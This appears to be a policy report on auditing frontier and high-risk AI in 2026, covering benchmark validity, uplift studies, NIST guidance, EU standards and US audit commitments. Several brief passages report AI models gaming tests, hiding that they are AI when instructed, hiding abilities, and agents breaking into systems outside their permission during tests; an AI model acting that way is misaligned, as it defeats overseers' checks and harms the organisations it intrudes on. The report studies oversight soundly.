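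Researchers can also check validity by comparing benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results ("convergent validity"), and tests of different abilities should not agree as closely ("discriminant validity"). The simplest model treats each score as partly the result of a hidden ability:

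score = (weight of the ability in this benchmark × the model's ability) + error

If two hacking tests rank ten models in nearly the same order, they probably measure something in common. But if a general-knowledge test produces that order too, the hacking tests may be measuring little more than how advanced each model is. To check this, auditors need both several tests of each ability and results from many models, which they may not have for the most dangerous abilities.

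### From a score to "safe enough"

An auditor with a valid score still needs a threshold, the score at which a model stops being safe enough. The strongest American models completed most of a simulated attack in July 2026, but an auditor can't tell from that result alone whether a company should release them. To reach a verdict, somebody has to estimate how often success in a simulation leads to success against a defended network, how many people would try, how much damage they would do and how much the model would add to their existing abilities. Then somebody has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. Only that last step is a political choice, but the estimates before it are so uncertain that two careful auditors could reach opposite verdicts from the same score.

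According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), there is little agreement even on which risks matter most or how they might arise. Employment law's four-fifths rule is fairly arbitrary, but it is still useful because it gives everyone the same threshold for deciding which hiring tools deserve a closer look. Frontier auditors have no common threshold, so two models with the same score can get different verdicts under their makers' own policies.

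The most direct evidence of danger is "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

To measure how much a model helps people with a task, researchers have to assign people at random to work with or without it and compare the results. That takes many participants. If 20% succeed without a model and 30% succeed with it, each group needs about 150 people before the difference is twice its standard error. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study that was too small to give statistically significant results.

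Uplift results also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models had often given novices incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. An auditor who had used the 2025 study to clear a whole type of product might therefore have been wrong about the next year's models, even if the verdict was right for the models tested. Even a precise, current figure would not settle the verdict, because whether an uplift of 10 points is acceptable depends on the task.

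### Audit tools and official guidance

Auditors complained about gaps in their tools before frontier models became the main concern. In a study first published in 2024, Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and surveyed hundreds of tools. They found many tools for evaluating systems and setting standards, but much less help with discovering harms or holding companies to account. The study predates most of today's AI agents and is now mainly of historical interest, but most recent official guidance is also about measurement.

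In the United States that guidance comes from NIST, and much of it is still in draft:

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, open for comment until March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for test results | Published in February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Tests designed for one organisation's needs | Draft, open for comment until October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft, open for comment until February 2027 |

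NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and its own advice as preliminary and voluntary. An international network of government testing bodies had reached only a "preliminary consensus" on good practice by February 2026, according to NIST (2026). NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. This flexibility suits a hospital or bank checking its own system, but auditors can't easily compare results if every organisation designs its own test.

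CAISSI published its draft on uplift on 24 November, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; "SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Common methods would make uplift studies easier to compare and combine, which matters when each one is small. But a guide to measuring uplift does not set a limit on how much is acceptable.

The centre has also advised testers on cheating, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts for signs of cheating, and closing loopholes in the tasks. An auditor who skips these steps may report a skill that the model doesn't have.

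None of these documents is a formal standard. NIST has released an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, a text it would develop and then hand to a standards organisation. The first full draft in that series came out in July 2026 and covered documentation rather than testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The European Union is also still waiting for its own standards.

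The White House has kept its framework for testing frontier models secret, so outside auditors can't use any thresholds it may contain. It said on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but didn't disclose the document or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The administration later refused to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

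### NIST's testing platform

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on data their developers have never seen, which reduces the risk that a model saw the questions in training. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. Data owners therefore don't need to build their own test systems.

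The first tasks on NIST's new AI evaluation platform measure performance at analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the platform as focused on safety analysis. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that a model's results may not carry over to new data or tasks and that a score is not an endorsement. The platform will accept very few additional tests and models in its first phase. It can't yet help an auditor decide whether a frontier model is dangerous, but a neutral body that keeps the test data secret would be useful for that too.

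### Faults that imperfect tests still find

Some of these weaknesses matter much less when a test finds a fault. One clear failure proves that a model can fail, even if the test is unrepresentative and nobody has agreed on a threshold. In the AI Security Institute's study of whether models admit to being AI, a single instruction to hide the fact cut the disclosure rate to below 30%, even in the best-performing models. A company that had promised its model would always answer this question honestly would have a problem to fix, whatever the exact rate. NIST's tests of facial recognition software were useful in the same way, because they exposed large differences in error rates between racial groups.

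This is a strong argument for testing now instead of waiting for better methods, but it doesn't justify drawing strong conclusions from how often a fault appears. When Anthropic's researchers searched for failures in several models, they warned that their frequency estimates were rough because they had deliberately sought interesting failures. Some test scenarios also contained details tailored to particular models, so a model with a lower failure rate was not necessarily safer. Whether a fault matters in practice depends on whether a similar situation could arise outside the test.

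A test that finds no failures proves much less than one that finds a failure. If a model fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that an auditor sees no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 1,000 conversations with no failures, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million conversations.

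Even that limit holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. An auditor could responsibly report it along with the number of tests, their source and a stated level of assurance, as some proposals for the profession recommend. To call the model safe, the auditor would also need to know whether 0.3% is acceptable. That rate might be acceptable for rude replies, but probably not for usable help with an attack.

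## The European Union's wait for standards and qualified assessors

Technical standards have legal force in the European Union, unlike NIST's voluntary guidance. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulators must presume that a company complies with the law if it follows certain official standards. By October 2026 only one of those standards was ready, and the EU had postponed its main rules for risky AI systems by at least a year, partly because the others were late.

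### How standards make broad duties checkable

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, policing or face recognition. Others are parts of products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The company that provides a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let humans oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure enough.

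An auditor can't check whether a CV-ranking tool is accurate enough until somebody decides what "enough" means. A harmonised standard fills in such details. It is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request, with an annex that matches legal requirements to its clauses. Companies don't have to use it, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator that doubts the system has to show that it breaks the law. Harmonised standards could give European auditors the agreed criteria that New York's law lacks, although they don't have to include a pass mark either.

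### Three and a half years to the first standard

The Commission first sends a request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, then writes the draft. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't write the text. The national members and other interested parties comment on the draft during the enquiry stage, and a formal vote normally follows. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks that it matches the law. Companies gain the presumption only once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

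In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first deadline was probably unrealistic. It allowed less than two years, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a European standard takes six years on average.

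In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed on an exceptional shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry goes well, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but they may publish a standard with faults that somebody has already pointed out.

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and companies have been able to rely on it since 14 October, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. The listing came three years and five months after the request, which is quick for a European standard.

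EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work: who is responsible, how it controls a system over its lifetime and what it documents. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything", because an auditor can use it to check a company's procedures but not to decide whether a particular system is accurate or fair.

The table matches the ten requested areas to the main standards listed in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

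| Area | Main standard | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (three areas) | prEN 18229, in separate parts | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
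| Robustness | No separate entry on the list | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, and a companion standard covers the firms that certify companies against it. But the Commission decided that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't fit the AI Act, so it asked for a new standard. A company with an ISO certificate is therefore not presumed to comply with the Act.

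The people who write standards are also in short supply, and the EU spends little on them. One EU programme has given just over €7 million to more than 900 experts in digital standards, or less than €8,000 each on average.

Outsiders can't easily find out who these experts work for, which matters because a company that helps write the standard helps decide what its own auditors will look for. In May 2025 somebody asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's members and the minutes of one of its working groups, according to a case document from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The case led to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

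### New dates for high-risk systems

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until standards or adequate substitutes were available. The rules would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed this, with a final date in case it never did, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which they adopted in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

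| High-risk systems | Original start | Commission's proposal | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The fixed dates are the same as the Commission's final dates, so under either version late standards can't delay the rules further unless the EU changes the law again. But with fixed dates, early standards can't bring the rules forward. Under the Commission's plan, if all the standards had been ready in January 2027, the rules for hiring tools would have started that July. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the delay may be longer than necessary.

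The delay also exempts more systems. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay there for years without any assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many AI products are updated so often that they will probably lose the exemption fairly soon, but the rule gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor.

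Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She mainly objects that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter rules could agree with her about the delay, because postponing a duty doesn't make compliance easier to check.

### Who needs a notified body

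Providers will assess most high-risk systems themselves. The others need a notified body, an assessor, usually a private firm, that a member state has approved to check products against EU law. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes notified bodies as responsible for systems used in hiring, education and policing. According to the omnibus, however, the only uses listed in the Act that currently involve them are biometric ones, such as face recognition and emotion recognition. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool in Europe will therefore be able to assess the tool itself, whereas New York requires an independent auditor.

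For AI in regulated products, the law on the product determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body (an outside assessor). Some of these laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also followed standards that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems, or "common specifications", the official substitute when standards aren't ready. Missing standards therefore increase demand for notified bodies, because manufacturers that could have assessed their own products have to wait for one. The notified body would then have to judge the system without an agreed standard.

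It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have approved for AI, and the omnibus gives no number. But it attributes the delay partly to the slow creation of national authorities and assessment frameworks, and several of its provisions make sense only if approved assessors are scarce.

The most important of these lets notified bodies that already check products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them before getting approval under the AI Act. These bodies must still meet some of the Act's conditions on independence and competence, and must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products start only about six months later, so if many bodies apply at the last moment, national authorities will have little time to examine their applications.

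This shortcut doesn't cover stand-alone biometric systems. Their assessors need approval under the AI Act itself, and the rules for these systems start eight months earlier, in December 2027.

The omnibus also lets firms apply for approval under the AI Act and a product law together, if the product law allows it. The European Commission has planned guidelines on the skills assessors need and how they get approval.

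An assessor's approval covers only certain kinds of AI. The omnibus divides the field into 22 codes, 11 for types of product, three for biometric uses and eight for technologies. A firm that wanted to assess software for reading X-rays would apply for the medical-device code and the code for systems that process images. If the manufacturer added a chatbot to explain the results, the firm would presumably need the generative AI code as well. The codes should prevent the problem New York had, where anyone sufficiently independent could carry out audits, but they also split a small supply of assessors into smaller groups.

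### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

Frontier models are even further from having standards. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for them. If the Commission asked in January 2027 and the first standard took as long as EN 18286, companies could rely on it from about June 2030.

Until then, companies can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025. However, the code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

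According to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), the most disputed question during the code's drafting was probably how much outside testing it should require. Industry representatives opposed mandatory tests by third parties. Soder and Oueslati replied that the EU already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also argued that outside testing would benefit small European firms. A carmaker can insist that its suppliers get certificates, but a start-up that builds on a large company's AI model has to take what the company offers, so it needs someone else to check the model.

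They knew evaluators were scarce, and proposed exempting companies only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final code is close to this. It asks companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning the most powerful models, to have qualified independent evaluators test them. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it can't find an evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

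The exemption is realistic, but it requires less of companies when evaluators are scarcer. If four companies released models in the same month, the few groups able to test them would have to turn some away, and those companies could truthfully report that they had found no evaluator. A company could also offer such restrictive terms that good evaluators refused. Soder and Oueslati wanted the Commission's AI Office to accredit evaluators, and they wanted governments to help pay for new ones. Without accreditation, companies can largely decide for themselves who counts as qualified.

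Soder and Oueslati expected a firm requirement to attract new evaluators, because evaluators could then count on finding clients. New York's experience suggests that this works only if companies believe somebody will enforce the rule.

### What the Commission can do, and with whom

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million, several hundred times the maximum fine for a violation of California's law. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model and can demand access to it, whereas the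 British and American testing bodies have to ask for access.

The omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over many products, such as chatbots, that companies build on their own models. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain how a system works. If the company resists, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million for the company in the example. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their work elsewhere.

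These powers would have helped the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, who saw only what OpenAI chose to give them. To use the powers, the AI Office needs staff who know what to ask for. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. It is unclear how many now do technical work. UK AISI, which has no duty to enforce a law, has more than 100 technical staff.

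The omnibus calls for "adequate" resources and enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but it gives no number and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure. It lets the office recover the cost of an investigation from a company that has broken the rules.

The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors. It is responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, but must delegate those checks to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. Both arrangements reduce the staff the office needs, but they also mean it will draw on the same small group of specialists as the companies it supervises, and will have to check those specialists for conflicts of interest.

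### Should audits wait for standards?

There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since auditors without a standard have to choose their own criteria. The omnibus adds that without standards and guidance, rules might vary between member states and cost companies more than they are worth. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the delay in the same way: companies should have the standards before they have the duties. (Danish Standards runs JTC 21's secretariat, so it is explaining a delay that its own committee helped to cause.)

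The EU's experience supports part of this argument. If the rules had started in August 2026, companies would have had no harmonised standard, because the Commission did not list the first one until October. Some manufacturers would have needed notified bodies that might not have existed.

But the EU has waited longer than the argument justifies. EN 18286 has been in force since October 2026, yet the duty it covers, to have a quality management system, starts in December 2027 along with the others. The EU could have started that duty earlier and postponed only the others. Auditors would then have had a year to practise on company procedures, which are easier to check than accuracy or fairness, and firms thinking of becoming notified bodies would have had some paying clients.

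The Act also allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when standards are late. The omnibus lists these specifications among the delayed items, so companies were waiting for the Commission as well as the standards bodies.

The EU hasn't always waited. Soder and Oueslati point out that the Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms even though few firms had experience of such work. Those audits may still be poor, as happened under New York's law, where nobody had agreed on a method. But early audits help auditors and regulators learn what a standard should contain.

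### Would a standing board do better?

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that waiting for a finished standard is a mistake because it will be out of date when it arrives. The paper notes that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and create images. Larger models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted. People find new ways to use old models, too. AutoGPT, a program released in 2023, turned a text generator into an agent that could pursue a plan over many steps. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous if, for example, better tools for designing biological agents become available.

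They go further and call fixed standards harmful, because organisations produce many inconsistent ones that companies ignore. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to develop and keep revising audit methods. The board would require auditors to examine how a company develops its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product. Their models for the board include the bodies that set accounting standards, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the American regulators of aviation and medicines.

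In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for producing a European standard from six years to four. Even four years may be too long for AI. Manheim and colleagues doubt that an AI standard will still be sufficient one year after it appears. That seems about right for tests of dangerous abilities, given how quickly the best models have outgrown hacking tests.

Their claim that fixed standards do harm is less convincing. EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, and good record-keeping will probably look much the same in five years. The standard is also close to what they want, since they argue that auditors should examine the process as well as the product. The draft standards on accuracy and cybersecurity are more likely to become outdated, but nobody can test that before they are in force.

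A board would not necessarily be faster. Europe has had a permanent group writing AI standards, JTC 21, since June 2021. Under the 2025 shortcut, it is supposed to start work on the next version of each standard as soon as the first comes out, which is a modest form of continuous revision. JTC 21's slowness has more to do with consultation, the Commission's checks and the supply of experts. A board could consult fewer people, but it would need many of the same experts, and giving its decisions legal force would be harder to justify. The Ombudsman's case shows that people already want to know who writes the standards, and they would have more reason to ask about a board that could change the rules within weeks. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn that industry can capture a standard-setter.

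Frequent revision also conflicts with the presumption of conformity. A company that spends a year meeting a standard expects to rely on it, and a medical device manufacturer can't redesign its product every time a board updates a test. For high-risk systems, stable standards for procedures and a faster process for test methods would probably work better than having either JTC 21 or a board set both.

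The case for a board is stronger for frontier models, where there are no standards to replace and the tests go out of date fastest. The AI Office could do part of a board's job by updating the code of practice, which is easier to change than a harmonised standard. That would take technical staff, whom the office also needs for its investigations.

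## American demands in 2026 that AI companies hire outside auditors

The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because standards and assessors weren't ready. In the United States, demand for auditors is already growing, although the country still has no agreed rules on who is qualified to do the work. Six AI companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with outside auditors, and in December they agreed to hire them by the end of the year. Illinois had already passed a law that requires yearly audits from 2028.

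### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is signatures. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that during tests their models had reached systems they weren't supposed to, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

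Each company promises four layers of checks. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry. An internal team makes sure these controls work, and an outside auditor also assesses them. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

The provision on outside audits is one sentence long. Companies must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

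This wording requires little. The words "or evaluator" let a company choose someone who only tests its models and never looks at how the company manages risk. "As intended" presumably means as the company intended. A company might plan to check one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking, and do so reliably. An auditor who kept to the wording would then have to confirm that the company's controls operate as intended, even if agents broke into something during the unchecked sessions.

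The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, so they may end up writing the criteria for their own audits. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It states that laws may eventually follow.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It had begun work in October with a 120-day clock and had told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The companies agreed to these deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

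| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

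Each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. The company might ask the auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own advice.

The board committee will probably also meet too early to learn much from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so few auditors who start in January will have finished by the end of the month. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

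After the December meeting, the companies had about 19 working days to find an auditor, though they had known since September that they would need one. The EU's code of practice lets a company go without an evaluator if it has searched for about that long without finding one. The accord has no such exemption, but it has no penalty for missing the deadline.

The auditor's job may have changed between September and December. The companies agreed in the White House statement to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Monitoring a model's safety is a bigger job than assessing whether a company's controls work, and it could mean continuous oversight, which is much more expensive. The statement may just be loosely worded, but an auditor negotiating a contract needs to know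 whether the job is monitoring or assessment.

### What the accord leaves open

An auditor who took one of these jobs would find little in the accord to settle a disagreement with the client:

| Question | What the companies have agreed |
|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition of independence |
| What standard applies? | The company's own intentions, and minimum internal standards from 31 January |
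| What may the auditor see? | Nothing specific |
| When must the auditor report? | No date |
| Who receives the report? | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows from a bad result? | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem |

Despite its loopholes, New York City's rule for hiring software is stricter than the accord on two of these points, because it bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest and requires employers to publish a summary of the results. The accord covers far more powerful systems, but a company could comply by giving an auditor black-box access and showing the report only to its board.

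The government may not learn much about the audits either. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that, under the December agreement, the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Faisal also notes that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. The September text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, but it is unclear whether there are others.

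### Which auditors the companies have chosen

No company appears to have named an auditor for the accord by early December. Anthropic came closest by announcing in October that METR, SecureBio and Accenture would evaluate its work. It could presumably present one of them as its auditor, and Accenture would be the most conventional choice.

METR takes no funding from frontier AI companies, so it can "partner" with one, as in the September wording, but it is harder to see how a company could "hire" it, as in the December wording. The White House may exclude the group with the most experience of this work if it insists on paid auditors. If it accepts unpaid ones, companies will rely on a nonprofit whose donors and staff already draw complaints about its independence.

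### Objections from audit firms

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomed the accord but called its silence on auditors' qualifications and conflicts of interest a critical gap. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and their customers could not tell which was better. An auditor might also audit controls it had helped design, or agree to such a narrow scope that readers would mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system.

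She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose their commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed, with accreditation where appropriate. She also thinks an audit needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to check a company's controls. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

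Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN made a similar demand three days later in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He argued that a credible audit market protects the public and protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

Both firms would profit from the rules they propose. Schellman already holds accreditations, so requiring one would keep out cheaper rivals and perhaps nonprofits such as METR. Desai's article discloses what her firm sells, and Sullivan is open about the commercial benefit. Their criticism of the accord is still correct, as anyone can confirm by reading its one sentence on audits. Their remedy deserves more suspicion, because an accredited firm with long experience of checking passwords and access logs may know very little about how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

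Desai gives one example of the two kinds of expertise working together. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and a company called AIUC have combined a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests suit products that change often. This service covers AI agents, but an auditor of a frontier developer would also have to examine the developer's unreleased models.

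### The White House's case for self-policing

The vice president said at the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

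Trump's argument was partly practical. He told reporters that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who use AI for harm.

He is right that few outsiders understand these models. If that is a reason not to send in government inspectors, it is also a reason to doubt the outside auditors his accord requires. The police can act only after somebody notices the harm, and they are better suited to catching criminals who misuse a model than to finding out why a company's own agents broke into another company.

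A better argument for a voluntary deal is that it can take effect sooner than a law. The companies agreed to have auditors in place about three months after signing, while Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. Congress has not agreed on a law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the deal only a start.

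Critics want legally binding measures. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers. Developers may face some liability even without new laws, since OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might struggle to defend that in court.

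### State laws on third-party audits

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers. California and Virginia have passed laws about the auditors themselves:

| Law | What it provides | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly compliance audit by an independent third party | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Working groups to develop standards and procedures for auditors | No |
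| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors and a ban on unregistered ones | No |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study of how the state could license auditors | No |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty starts a year later. The duty applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first fine would probably be no more than the price of a thorough audit, so a company that skipped one would have little to gain or lose.

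In most other respects, the Illinois law closely resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to DLA Piper (2026). All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from disclosure to verification. For example, an auditor could check whether a company had done a risk assessment without publishing it, which the Midas Project could not do from outside.

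The law also has rules on auditors' access, on reporting, and on keeping and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It covers several questions that the accord does not. But each developer still writes the framework it is audited against, so companies with vague policies will again get easier audits.

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called it one of the strongest safety laws of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm thinks that Illinois, California and New York have in effect created a national standard. For audits, the Illinois law alone may be enough, because developers usually offer the same models in every state, so an audit required there would also cover the models that customers use elsewhere.

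California has begun by regulating the supply of audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene interested groups to write the standards, while AB 1405 bars anyone not on the state's register from offering or conducting an AI audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two laws as complementary but gives no starting dates. If the register opens before the standards are finished, officials will have to decide whom to admit without them. Slow registration could also worsen the shortage of auditors for a while, because most of the signatories are based in California.

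Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a bill. The coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 and hopes the state will attract new audit firms. Its optimism is to be expected, because it advised legislators in Illinois and testified for the California bills.

The coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a client's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The case shows that a bad audit can ruin an auditor, but the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving the accounts. That risk is also a weaker deterrent when the public never sees the audit, and the accord allows audits to be kept private.

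### The federal order and the bills in Congress

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on government testers and doesn't require outside audits. Developers may volunteer a model for government tests of its hacking abilities. If the model crosses a classified threshold, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's lead in AI.

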